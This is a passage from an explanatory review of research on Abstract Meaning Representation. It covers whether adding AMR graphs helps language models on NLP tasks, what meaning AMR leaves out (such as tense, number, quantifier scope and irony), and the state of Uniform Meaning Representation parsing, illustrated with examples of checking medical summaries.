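The ten-point gain in the first row is the study's strongest result for AMR prompting. However, three worked examples without the graph raised the score by twelve points, and adding the graph to them raised it by only one more. The examples and the graph may both have helped mainly by showing Llama what a summary should contain. Phi-3 gained nothing from the graph, and Mistral's score with three examples fell from 80 to 77 when the graph was added.

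Raut and colleagues conclude that graphs can help with long texts, but their results on other long tasks don't support this. Llama did no better with graphs on questions that came with ten documents each, and its results on document-level entailment were inconsistent. They suggest that ten short documents differ from one long conversation, which may be right but would need a separate test.

They also report a gain for Phi-3 on SNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs for testing entailment. Without worked examples, its F1, averaged over the classes, rose from 27 to 39, but its accuracy fell from 77% to 67%. An F1 of 27 is hard to reconcile with 77% accuracy on three classes of about equal size. Malformed answers probably counted as extra classes and lowered the average.

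The models could read the graphs to some extent. Given three examples and only the graph of a passage, Llama answered questions with an F1 of 48, compared with 59 when given the text instead, so it evidently got much of the content from the graph.

### Training the model to use graphs

A model trained on little AMR might need further training before it can benefit from the graph. In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two remedies and reported gains from both. They also tested syntax trees and first-order logic, and most of their scores are averages over all three structures.

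One remedy, which required no training, was to describe the graph in words. A program used a template to turn each triple into a sentence, so an ARG0 edge from see-01 to a person became a statement that the person is the doer of the action. GPT-4o mini then polished the sentences. On PAWS, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.6 with the text alone, 36.4 with the raw graph added, and 44.8 with the description added instead. GPT-4o mini itself gained less than a point on PAWS and did worse on six of the ten tasks.

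Llama's gain may not come from the graph's structure. GPT-4o mini had access to the original sentence while polishing the description, so Llama received a stronger model's restatement of the sentence. A fair comparison would have tested Llama with a plain paraphrase that GPT-4o mini wrote without any graph.

The other remedy was fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama on ten tasks at once and attached a structure to half of the training examples. According to the abstract, these structures were put into words, but the published training examples contain the raw graph or tree. On PAWS, the model scored 81.0 with structures, while a model trained only on text scored 68.9. The work is known for this gain of about 12 F1 points. The gain on SNLI was larger, from 35.5 to 54.9.

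The quality of the graphs made a large difference in a smaller test. Zhang and colleagues picked 70 flawed graphs per task and corrected them. Descriptions based on the flawed graphs lowered GPT-4o mini's PAWS score by 6.1 points, while descriptions based on the corrected graphs raised it by 1.4. At those rates, adding descriptions would do more harm than good once about one graph in five was flawed. This estimate is very rough, because with only 70 items a single answer changes the score by about 1.4 points. But flawed graphs lowered scores in all three models and all five tasks tested.

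### Whether the notation is to blame

Chudoba, Wiktorski and Alyaev argue in *Revisiting Structured Representation Use in LLM* that the problem is AMR in particular, not structure in general. Language models learn from huge amounts of code but very little AMR. If unfamiliar notation causes the harm, the same kind of information should be more useful as Python code or as RDF, a common format for writing facts as triples.

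They tested five models on 500 items from each of four tasks. They used the prompt of Jin and colleagues and a revised version that told the model to ignore irrelevant context and put the structure in a code block. The table shows the change from a plain prompt, averaged over the five models.

| Added to the prompt | Translation | PAWS | PubMed45 | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMR, original prompt | −3.6 | −1.8 | −5.7 | +1.3 |
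| AMR, revised prompt | −0.3 | +0.3 | +6.3 | −3.0 |
| RDF, revised prompt | −0.3 | +2.0 | +13.5 | −0.4 |
| Python code, revised prompt | −0.3 | +1.0 | +12.6 | −1.9 |

RDF and code did much better than AMR on PubMed45, which fits the explanation. On the other tasks the differences were small. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the notation. On PubMed45, the revised prompt turned AMR's average loss of 5.7 points into a gain of 6.3. One small model, Granite 3.3 2B, went from 19.2 to 59.6. Since the plain prompt did not include the advice about irrelevant context, some of the gain might have come from that advice alone.

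The comparison of notations has another weakness. GPT-4o mini wrote the AMR, the RDF and the code separately, each from the original text. General models make many mistakes when writing AMR, so the AMR versions may have been less accurate as well as less familiar. Converting the same gold graphs into all three notations would separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of familiarity.

Chudoba and colleagues also found that putting triples into words, rather than inserting them unchanged, lowered scores on translation and PubMed45 by roughly three points. This conflicts with the idea that plain English is the best form for a graph. Structures tended to help models that were weak at a task and to have little effect or do some harm when a model was already strong. Zhang and colleagues had found the same pattern.

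### The fine-tuning gains disappear

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a new version of the fine-tuning experiment, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They kept nine of the ten original tasks and dropped Logic because its training data was synthetic and they couldn't recreate it. A dedicated parser produced the graphs. For each condition, they chose the learning rate that worked best on separate validation data, so that neither the text-only model nor the one with graphs had an advantage. They then repeated the training with different random seeds.

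The table sets their results for Llama, trained on all tasks together, beside those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Task | Original, text only | Original, with structures | Rerun, text only | Rerun, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 35.5 | 54.9 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| PAWS | 68.9 | 81.0 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 75.6 | 83.7 | 96.2 | 96.5 |
| SPIDER | 41.2 | 48.9 | 57.1 | 58.3 |
| PubMed45 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
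| WMT16 | 29.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 29.2 |

On most tasks, the model with graphs did far better in the rerun than in the original experiment. Its gains over the text-only model vanished because the text-only model improved even more. The clearest sign of a problem in the original experiment is the text-only model's score of 35.5 on SNLI. Random guessing among three classes would score about 33, and BERT, a much older and smaller model, reaches about 91% accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter text-only model had learned almost nothing about the task from its training.

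On translation, where the two text-only scores agree, the original gain was only 1.2 points. The original gains were largest on SNLI and PAWS, where the text-only model scored furthest below what it could achieve. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the original result to a faulty configuration. The exact fault is unknown, and Zhang and colleagues have not released their code.

Nguyen and colleagues compared text alone with text plus AMR for two models on nine tasks, training either on all tasks together or on each one separately. Of the 36 comparisons, two showed significant differences. Qwen did better with text alone on SNLI, and Llama did better with AMR added on SPIDER. At the usual threshold of 5%, chance alone would produce about two significant differences in 36 comparisons.

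However, some of the published p-values don't fit the published averages. Qwen's SPIDER score rose from 59.2 to 61.9 with graphs, and the scores varied by only about one point between runs. An ordinary t-test on five runs would give a p-value below 0.01, but the paper gives 0.19. The same test would also make Qwen's loss on news topics, from 92.3 to 91.2, significant. The exact count of two is therefore doubtful, but the results still show small differences in both directions. Any real benefit is most likely in database queries, where both models improved when trained on all tasks together, though neither did when trained on that task alone.

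### Harder tasks and other ways to add the graph

Several of the nine tasks were so easy for these models that no extra input could have helped much. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added four tasks with longer texts: finding the participants of an event in a passage, summarising news, judging entailment on deliberately difficult pairs, and answering logic questions about a text. They placed each sentence's graph directly after the sentence. Across both models and both ways of training, the average changes ranged from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.5, and ten of the 16 were losses.

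The graphs never improved the news summaries, which is evidence against the idea that AMR helps with long texts in general. But the news passages had at most ten sentences and were not conversations, so Llama's gain on chat summaries when given no worked examples could still be real.

The models might also have learned to ignore the graphs, so Nguyen and colleagues trained the versions that had already learned to write sentences from AMR graphs. On most tasks these versions did no better, and often did slightly worse. Llama's translation score dropped from 29.2 to 27.4.

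They also tried two graph encoders, which turn the graph into vectors instead of bracketed text. These systems did no better overall, though each was trained only once. They then ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model once in each condition. The version with graphs was ahead in 9 of 18 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

### A test for relations

These results show that the graphs did not help, but they don't show why. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the models could already work out from the text who did what to whom. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a piece of text. For a text r of n tokens that follows some context c,

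perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(rᵢ | r₁ … rᵢ₋₁, c) )

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones.

The experiment used 178 sentences from PAWS with their AMR graphs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the relations in each graph in plain English. For a graph of John giving Mary a book, the description would be "John gave a book. The recipient of the book was Mary." The researchers then measured how well Llama and Qwen predicted each description from the sentence alone and from the sentence with its graph. If the graph supplies relations that a model could not find in the sentence, adding it should make the description much easier to predict.

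In a third condition, used as a control, the model received the sentence and a list of the graph's node labels, without any edges. For the nurse sentence, the list would be give-01, nurse, drug, patient and the minus sign, with nothing to show who gave what to whom.

| Model | Sentence alone | With the graph | With node labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no further training | 4.42 | 3.64 | 3.72 |
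| Llama, trained on PAWS text | 3.58 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Qwen, no further training | 19.11 | 14.91 | 14.34 |
| Qwen, trained on PAWS text | 5.10 | 4.47 | 4.55 |

Most of the improvement from adding the graph must come from something other than its edges. The full graph lowered Llama's perplexity from 4.42 to 3.64, but a list of the node labels alone (last column) lowered it to 3.72, which is about 90% of the improvement. For untrained Qwen, the list did slightly better than the graph. The drop is therefore weak evidence that AMR teaches the model about relations. Claude wrote the descriptions from the graphs, so they repeat many of the graphs' words, and seeing those words in advance makes them easier to predict. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that formal-looking input makes a model assign higher probability to short, factual sentences.

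The probe doesn't entirely rule out that the edges help. In six of the eight model versions, perplexity was slightly lower with the full graph than with the labels alone, though the paper includes no significance test for this difference. Perplexity also depends on wording, so a model could correctly represent who received the drug and still assign a low probability to Claude's phrasing. A more direct test would be to swap ARG0 and ARG1 in the graph and check whether the model's answers change.

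### Can a graph add anything to its own sentence?

Nguyen and colleagues also make an argument from principle. A parser builds the graph from the sentence and nothing else, so the graph can't contain more information than the sentence does. In the terms of information theory, if S is the sentence, Y the correct answer, and A the graph that a fixed parser derives from S, then

I(Y; S, A) = I(Y; S)

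where I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. For an ideal reader, who draws every possible conclusion from S, adding A changes nothing.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a graph could help real readers, who are not ideal, by making the structure explicit. Jin and colleagues compare this to arithmetic, where "three hundred eighty-eight plus twelve" has the same content as "388 + 12", but a much simpler procedure can add the numbers in the second form. They make the point precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a job. In their terms, a representation is good if a short program can produce the answer from it.

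That advantage matters most to someone about to build or train the program. A finished language model already has a procedure, learned mostly from ordinary text. The best representation for it is whichever leads to the fewest errors, and this may be the original sentence even if a graph would be simpler for a program designed from scratch. This would explain why AMR often helped earlier systems trained to use it. It explains less well why fine-tuning with graphs didn't help Llama and Qwen. Most likely, these models already extract the relations from text so well that there was little left to simplify.

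The argument from information also leaves out the knowledge that the parser can add to the graph from its training. One of the PAWS sentences in the probe is about "Captain", which was hulked in 1739 and later broken up. The sentence doesn't identify Captain as a ship, but the parser's graph has a node for one. A reader who doesn't know that hulking means stripping an old ship for use as a store or a prison would learn something from that node. The equation still holds, because it assumes a reader who has all the parser's knowledge.

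The graph's usefulness depends on whether the parser or the language model has more of the relevant knowledge. A dedicated parser follows AMR's conventions more accurately than a language model does, but a large language model usually contains far more knowledge about the world, which helped GPT-4o outperform AMRBart on unfamiliar concepts. An incorrect parse can also introduce a mistake that the text alone would not have caused.

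So the principle doesn't settle the matter, and the case against augmentation rests on experiments with clear limits. Nguyen and colleagues ran repeated tests only on 8-billion-parameter models, studied no representation besides AMR, and did not measure how much parser errors affected the results. They also did not add graphs during pretraining, when a model might learn to use them more thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with a gigabyte of structures. With this pretraining, AMR's average effect after fine-tuning fell from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 1.2, but this is weak evidence because their other fine-tuning results have problems. All the models in these studies are weak by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models have generally gained less from added structure, so the leading ones probably have little to gain on tasks like these.

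### A better answer or an easier check

The graph might still help a person check the model's work. The experiments so far measured only the model's answers. If a graph leaves accuracy at 92%, it might still help a reviewer find some of the remaining errors. It could also improve the answers without helping the reviewer.

For inspection, it also matters whether the model used the graph at all. Jin and colleagues removed increasing shares of either the text or the graph from GPT-4's prompt in a name-finding task. Performance fell sharply as the text was removed but only slightly as the graph was, so GPT-4 evidently relied mostly on the text. Their step-by-step check of the PAWS answers found that the comparison of the two graphs was nearly always accurate, but one verdict in five did not agree with it. A reviewer who trusted the verdict because the comparison was accurate would therefore sometimes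 have been misled.

People also have to be able to read the graph. The annotators who checked sentences against graphs for Manning and colleagues all had AMR training, so their ratings don't show how well an untrained reader would do. In *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026), people solved 85% of the problems in a reference task when the problems were in English and 74% when they were in an abstract notation. Language models fell from 95.1% to 79.7%. This evidence is indirect, because the notation wasn't AMR, whose labels are mostly English words, and solving a problem is different from checking a text for errors. Still, a doctor with no AMR training might well find fewer errors in a bracketed graph than in a plain sentence.

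Researchers could measure this directly in a user study by planting lost negations, swapped roles and invented times in summaries of patients' charts and asking doctors to find them. One group would work from the text alone and another from the text and its graphs. The researchers would have to record false alarms and the time taken as well as the errors found. Some of the graphs should contain typical parser mistakes, to test whether doctors trust them too readily.

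Such a study would also need a control like the list of node labels in the perplexity probe. Doctors with graphs might find more errors only because the graphs made them read more slowly or drew their attention to the important words. A third group could receive the text with the same words highlighted but no relations marked. If that group found as many errors, the hospital could highlight the important words instead of using a parser.

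## What AMR leaves out of a sentence's meaning

A better parser could fix many of the errors described so far, but even a gold graph omits the parts of meaning that AMR cannot represent. When two sentences differ only in one of those parts, their graphs are identical, so they get a perfect match on every graph score.

### Has stopped, will stop

"The patient has stopped the medication" and "The patient will stop the medication" both have this graph:

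```
(s / stop-01
   :ARG0 (p / patient)
   :ARG1 (m / medication))
```

If the chart has "will stop" but the summary has "has stopped", a doctor might prescribe a new drug straight away while the patient is still taking the old one, and the two could interact. A program that compares the AMR graphs of the two sentences won't detect the error.

AMR's designers deliberately left out tense, number and articles. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013) explain in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking* that this speeds up annotation, and that they had no satisfactory way to represent these features. Teaching slides by Bonn, Flanigan and colleagues (2023), *Meaning Representations for Natural Languages Tutorial Part 2*, show "eating", "eats", "ate" and "will eat" all becoming eat-01.

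The graph also omits aspect, or how an event unfolds over time. "The patient takes aspirin" describes a habit and belongs in the list of regular medications, while "The patient took aspirin" may describe taking a single tablet. Someone inspecting the graphs could not tell a long-term treatment from a one-off dose.

AMR does record time when separate words express it. "Tomorrow" and "after the operation" each get a `:time` edge, so if a summary changes "will stop tomorrow" to "has stopped", a program can at least detect the missing edge.

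### One dose or several

"The nurse missed a dose" and "The nurse missed the doses" also share a graph, so an inspector could not tell whether the nurse missed one dose or several. Bonn and colleagues give a single node, `(c / cat)`, for "a cat", "the cat", "cats" and "the cats", and in their slides they call the removal of features like definiteness "controversial". AMR does record exact numbers, so "four doses" would get the edge `:quant 4`.

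AMR also drops articles, which can matter just as much. Suppose a patient's chart contains a warning from a drug trial, "A patient died after the injection", and this becomes "The patient died after the injection" in the summary. The summary reports the death of the person the chart is about, but the two sentences have the same AMR graph.

### Every doctor saw a patient

"Every doctor saw a patient" can mean that each doctor saw some patient, possibly a different one each time. It can also mean that there was one patient whom all the doctors saw. In logic, the two readings are:

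∀x [ doctor(x) → ∃y [ patient(y) ∧ see(x, y) ] ]

∃y [ patient(y) ∧ ∀x [ doctor(x) → see(x, y) ] ]

The formulas differ in scope, meaning how much of the statement each quantifier ("every" or "a") applies to. AMR represents both with the same graph. The doctor is the ARG0 of see-01, the patient is the ARG1, and "every" is just a modifier of the doctor, since AMR has no universal quantifier. An inspector can't tell from the graph whether ten doctors all saw the same patient or each saw a different one.

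*Modeling Quantification and Scope in Abstract Meaning Representations* (Pustejovsky, Xue and Lai, 2019) compares "Everyone in the room listened to a talk", where there is one talk, with "Everyone drank a coffee at noon", where each person has a cup. AMR represents the talk and the coffee in the same way, so it doesn't show this difference. The English wording alone doesn't either, but readers usually know which reading is meant.

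Scope matters more when a sentence contains a negation. Pustejovsky and colleagues show a graph with survive-01, a passenger and a minus sign that fits both "no one survived" and "there is a passenger who did not survive". If the sentence were about patients, an inspector could not tell from the graph whether one patient had died or all of them had.

*Separating Argument Structure from Logical Structure in AMR* (2019) traces the trouble with negation to AMR's treatment of a graph as a list of statements joined by "and". If any statement is dropped from such a list, the rest should still follow from the original. This works for "Mary left yesterday", which implies "Mary left". But dropping the minus sign that marks negation in "Mary did not leave" also produces "Mary left", which does not follow. The error arises because AMR treats the minus sign as one more item on the list instead of an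 operator that applies to the other items. This is why counting shared nodes and edges failed to reveal the lost negation in the nurse summary.

AMR does better with negation and obligation. Banarescu and colleagues give different graphs for "The boy doesn't have to go" and "The boy must not go". The minus sign that marks negation is attached to the obligation in the first graph and to the going in the second. A summary that turned an optional drug into a forbidden one would therefore have a different graph from its source.

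### Certainty, hints and irony

AMR records degrees of certainty only coarsely. If a medical chart contains a note that a cancer may have come back, the graph places the concept possible-01 above the cancer's return, so an inspector can see that nobody has confirmed it. But possible-01 has no scale, so a remote possibility looks the same as a serious worry unless an extra word marks the difference.

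AMR omits some differences in certainty. Banarescu and colleagues give one graph for "The boy doesn't think the team will win" and "The boy thinks the team won't win". But a doctor who doesn't think a patient has cancer may have no opinion yet, while one who thinks the patient doesn't have cancer has reached a judgement. An inspector who saw only the graph could not tell which of these the patient's chart reports.

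As with wishes, the event in the graph of a denial may never have happened. In the graph for "The nurse denied giving the patient the drug", the give-01 node has no minus sign, so a program could record the drug as given. *Intensionalizing Abstract Meaning Representations* (2021) discusses related problems with representing what people want or believe. Mansouri describes one remedy, a new `:content` role that marks the content of a wish or belief.

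An implicature is something a speaker suggests without stating it. "The surgeon was sober today" suggests that the surgeon often isn't, but its AMR graph contains only the surgeon, the sobriety and the day. According to Bonn and colleagues, annotators represent the direct content of a sentence and add what it suggests only when they can do so consistently.

AMR leaves out irony for the same reason. "Another brilliant decision" has the same graph whether a colleague means it as praise or as a complaint. A personal wiki page, *Abstract Meaning Representation*, lists quotation marks among the things AMR drops, so if a note said that an "expert" checked the dose, its graph would lose the writer's scorn. A person comparing the original sentences would at least see the quotation marks.

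AMR keeps most differences of vocabulary. In Bonn and colleagues' slides, for example, "terrified" and "afraid" become terrify-01 and fear-01. "I am ecstatic" and "I am happy" should therefore also have different AMRs, although Mansouri lists them as a pair that AMR can fail to distinguish.

Sometimes the sentence pattern adds a meaning that the verb lacks. In "The patient sneezed the tissue off the bed", the ordinary sense of "sneeze" has no role for a thing that moves. Standard AMR often attaches such roles unnaturally or leaves them out, so Claire Bonial and others designed additional frames for these patterns and annotated 355 examples with them (in Zhao, Post and Hoefer, 2026, *Proceedings of The Seventh International Workshop on Designing Meaning Representations*).

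### Accurate sentences in a misleading text

Suppose a patient starts an antibiotic on Monday and gets a rash on Tuesday. The chart records that a test ruled out the antibiotic and that a new soap caused the rash. A summary of the chart reads: "The patient started an antibiotic on Monday. A rash appeared on Tuesday."

Both sentences are accurate, and both graphs have a match in the chart. Most doctors would still conclude that the antibiotic caused the rash, and one might add a false allergy to the patient's record.

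A sentence-by-sentence check cannot catch this, even with perfect parsing and alignment. If D is the chart and s₁ to sₙ are the sentences of the summary, the check establishes that D supports each sentence. It follows that D also supports all of them together:

if D ⊨ s₁, …, D ⊨ sₙ, then D ⊨ s₁ ∧ … ∧ sₙ

The reader infers the false statement r, "the antibiotic caused the rash", because the text puts the two events next to each other and omits the test result. r does not follow from the sentences, and the check never tests it because it isn't written anywhere.

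AMR also leaves out the order and purpose of an argument. Within one sentence, it can record a purpose, a cause or a concession such as "although". But a writer can also put "The drug works well" and "Two patients had seizures" in separate sentences. The seizures then sound like a reason for caution if they come last, or a minor drawback if they come first. A set of sentence graphs is the same in either order, so it doesn't capture this difference.

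The logic above also assumes that the sentences are about the same people. AMR annotators work on each sentence without its context, so "She went home" gets a node labelled `she`. If the chart says that Mrs Hall had a scan and Mrs Brown went home, the summary "Mrs Hall had a scan. She went home" could pass if each sentence is checked separately. Part of AMR 3.0 has an extra layer that links mentions across sentences. A checker with such links could find this error, but the links would not help with the rash.

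To find omissions that matter, it would be more useful to guess what a reader will conclude from the summary and check that against the chart than to have a program list everything the summary lacks. For example, someone could ask a person who had read only the summary, "What caused the rash?" and compare the answer with the chart. A full list of omissions would be very long, because most of them are intentional.

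### Two readings and one graph

"The nurse did not give the drug because the patient was asleep" is ambiguous. The nurse may have withheld the drug because the patient was sleeping, or given it for some other reason. AMR can represent both readings:

| Where the minus sign goes | Meaning |
|---|---|
| on the giving | the patient missed the drug, because of being asleep |
| on the cause | being asleep was not the reason for giving the drug |

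An annotator or parser normally writes only one of these graphs. An inspector who sees the minus sign on "give" will conclude that the patient missed the drug, and nothing in the graph shows that the sentence could also mean the patient got it. The gold corpus seldom includes the other reading, since most of its graphs had only one annotator.

People who annotate the same sentences often disagree. The three annotators in *Spanish Abstract Meaning Representation* (2022) often did, mostly because they interpreted the sentences differently. For "They ignore the official's proposal", one graph can treat the proposal as a plain noun and another can treat it as a thing that the official proposed, without either misrepresenting the sentence.

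Research on entailment indicates how much disagreement ambiguity can cause. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* describes a 2023 experiment in which people labelled ambiguous sentences, then versions rewritten to have only one reading.

Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 with the rewritten versions. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) also reports that annotators accepted 96.7% of the true readings as plausible when they saw those readings written out. Annotators could therefore recognise several readings, but a single label could not record them. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should treat such disagreement as information about coexisting readings rather than as noise. These figures are for entailment labels, but a format with one graph per sentence has the same limitation.

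An engineer could keep several of a parser's candidate graphs and show an inspector any that place the minus sign differently. Kumar and colleagues used disagreement as a warning of parser errors, but some of it may reflect real ambiguity. Another option is a notation such as Yarn, described in one of the papers collected by Zhao and colleagues. A single Yarn structure can represent a set of possible readings.

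### English concepts in other languages

AMR takes most of its concepts from English, which makes it awkward for other languages. Banarescu and colleagues invented a frame, responsible-41, because English has no verb meaning "to be responsible for". They note that Chinese does have such a verb, so its speakers can say the equivalent of "the boy responsibles the work".

The Spanish sentence "Ignoran la propuesta del funcionario" ("They ignore the official's proposal") has no word for "they", because the verb ending carries that information. To adapt AMR to Spanish, annotators created a concept called `third-person-plural-sinnombre` for the missing subject and used Spanish verb senses such as ignorar-01 and proponer-01. If a hospital compared a Spanish chart with an English summary, the program would need a mapping from proponer-01 to propose-01. A parser could instead turn the Spanish text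 directly into English AMR, but it would have to map every Spanish verb to the nearest English sense, losing distinctions that English lacks.

Most languages have no equivalent of PropBank. Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) therefore provides general roles such as actor, undergoer and theme, according to the *Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) 0.9 Specification* (2022). Annotators can create verb entries as they work. UMR also has labels for grammatical number beyond singular and plural, for languages with special forms for two or a few people.

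### Adding scope, time and certainty

Pustejovsky and colleagues proposed a small addition to AMR for scope, and were already calling the result UMR. A new node at the root indicates which quantifier applies first. For the reading in which each doctor saw some patient, the graph would be:

```
(s / scope
   :pred (s2 / see-01
            :ARG0 (d / doctor
                     :quant (e / every))
            :ARG1 (p / patient))
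   :ARG0 d
   :ARG1 p)
```

The scope node's ARG0 has the wider scope. Swapping d and p in the last two lines gives the reading with one patient for all the doctors. The event itself stays the same, so people can still read who saw whom. But a program that expects the main event at the root now finds `scope` there, and annotators have to decide which argument has the wider scope, which plain AMR doesn't require. The 2019 paper contains no annotation trial, so it doesn't show how often annotators would agree.

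Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), an older notation, already handles scope. Pustejovsky and colleagues object that its flat structures have no visible core and are hard to inspect. A program called ACE parses text into MRS using a handwritten grammar of English. In a test reported in *Scoring Both Directions* (Dan, 2026), ACE reached an F1 of 91.0 on predicates and their arguments. Claude Opus 5, without special training, reached 65.5 and got about 1% of the graphs exactly right. The comparison favours ACE because the reference graphs came from the same grammar's collection. Still, a strong general model evidently does not learn a richer notation on its own.

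UMR has since grown well beyond scope. Each sentence has a graph much like an AMR graph, with added labels for aspect, number and certainty. A second graph covers the document and links events to times, to the people who vouch for them, and to earlier mentions. Following the specification, the two medication sentences would differ in one link:

```
"has stopped":   :temporal ((DCT :before s1s))
"will stop":     :temporal ((DCT :after s1s))
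both:            :modal ((AUTH :FullAff s1s))
```

`DCT` is the document's creation time, `AUTH` is its author, and `s1s` is the stopping event. `FullAff` means that the author presents the event as certain.

The sentence-level graphs would still be identical. The specification's example is a news story about the businessman Edmund Pope. His conviction last week and his future return home both have the labels `Performance` and `FullAff`. Only the document graph places the conviction in the past and the return in the future.

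| Pair with the same AMR graph | Where UMR records the difference |
|---|---|
| has stopped / will stop the medication | document graph, as a time link |
| takes aspirin / took aspirin once | sentence graph, as aspect |
| missed a dose / missed the doses | sentence graph, as number |
| each doctor saw some patient / all saw the same one | sentence graph, with a scope node |
| a patient died / the patient died | document graph, if the text mentioned the patient before |
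| sincere praise / sarcasm | nowhere |

The document graph also records denials. For "He denied any wrongdoing", the specification links Pope to the wrongdoing with the label `FullNeg`, because Pope says it did not happen. Such a link would show a program that the nurse rejects the claim about the drug, so the program would not list the drug as given.

All this makes annotation harder. The AMR guidelines ran to 50 pages in 2013, while the UMR specification has more than 8,700 lines. The second sentence of the Pope story needs ten document-level links, and at least one looks wrong. According to the explanation, the authority that charged Pope presents the spying as certain, but the link points to the conviction. If the people who wrote the rules make mistakes like this, annotators and parsers will too.

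### What UMR parsers and generators can do so far

Version 1.0 of the UMR corpus has only 2,022 sentence graphs in six languages, 209 of them English. In *SETUP*, Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein (2025) count 210,237 graphs in version 2.0, of which 175,268 are Czech and 29,912 are English. AMR 3.0 has about twice as many English graphs. A large portion of UMR's English graphs come from people playing the video game Minecraft, and a typical sentence is "[Builder picks up a purple block at X:1 Y:2 Z:2]".

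There is also less reliable data than the corpus's size suggests. The *UMR Parsing Shared Task* (2026), from ÚFAL, the Prague linguistics institute that co-develops the corpus, divides the training data into "clean" and "dirty" parts. The clean part is typically very small, and the much larger dirty part is imperfect or incomplete.

Markle and colleagues first tried an existing method that parses text into AMR and uses rules to convert the result to UMR. Its best Smatch score was 0.65 on ordinary English and 0.31 on the Minecraft sentences. They then fine-tuned five AMR parsers directly on UMR. The best, based on BiBL, scored 0.89.

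This is higher than SPRING's 0.845 on AMR 3.0, but it doesn't mean that UMR is easier to parse, because most of the test sentences are about Minecraft and a parser can learn their repetitive patterns. Markle and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuned parser does worse on ordinary sentences, but give no separate score for them. For "Yes, even flowers have thorns", the parser produced a graph about confirming something "even if", and left out "have". A competing parser included "have" but reversed its roles, so that the thorns have the flowers.

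The gold graph for that sentence is questionable too. Its root is "flower" rather than "have", so it means "even flowers that have thorns" under the convention in Bonn and colleagues' slides, where "cats eat cheese" and "cats that eat cheese" differ in their root. A parser that correctly makes "have" the root can therefore lose points when scored against this graph.

The first shared task on UMR parsing, held in 2026, was a harder test, covering seven languages and both kinds of graph. Only two systems took part, scoring 19.43% and 19.35%. These scores are not comparable with Smatch scores on English sentences. The task also required systems to link nodes to words, and according to ÚFAL, a missing link lowers the score for every relation and attribute of the node. The organisers found that document-level meaning was particularly difficult. UMR uses that level to record whether the patient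 has stopped the medication or will stop it.

*Subtask-Aware Uniform Meaning Representation Parsing* (Chun, 2026) instead divides UMR parsing among separate models, including one for time links and one for certainty. This method needs no UMR training data and scores higher than the original baseline.

Generation from UMR is at a similar stage. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* reports the first experiments, which used version 1.0, with only 100 English sentences for training and 30 for testing. Existing AMR generators copied UMR's labels into the text, as in a sentence that began "Full-affirmative, though, the first singular thought". Converting the graphs to AMR before generating gave better text, but the conversion deletes aspect, one of the things that UMR adds. Fine-tuning the AMR generators on UMR worked best, with a BERTScore of 0.825 for English and 0.882 for Chinese.

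BERTScores are hard to interpret. An AMR generator without fine-tuning scored 0.70, yet people rated its sentences 1.37 out of 4 for adequacy. For Navajo, a fine-tuned model scored 0.80, but a speaker judged its output to be nonsense. Adding document graphs to training made almost no difference in English (0.824, against 0.825 without them), so there is no sign yet that generators use the graphs' time links to choose a tense.

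Some omissions can already be repaired with smaller changes. Banarescu and colleagues suggested in 2013 that an automatic step could add tense and number to finished AMR graphs. Mansouri describes a scheme with labels for past, now and future, and a system called A³ that adds information about numbers, articles and quantifiers. *Enhancing Structured Meaning Representations with Aspect Classification* (2026) describes AutoAspect, which uses fixed rules to assign UMR's aspect labels. Lee and colleagues used a grammar program to add tense tags to AMR nodes.

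A hospital that mainly needs to distinguish "has stopped" from "will stop" would probably do better with a tense label on each AMR event than with full UMR. The grammar program can get the tense directly from "has" or "will", while a UMR parser has to place the event correctly in a document graph. Denials, reported opinions and references across sentences need something like that graph, but the available parsers still handle these too poorly for an inspector to rely on them without reading the text.
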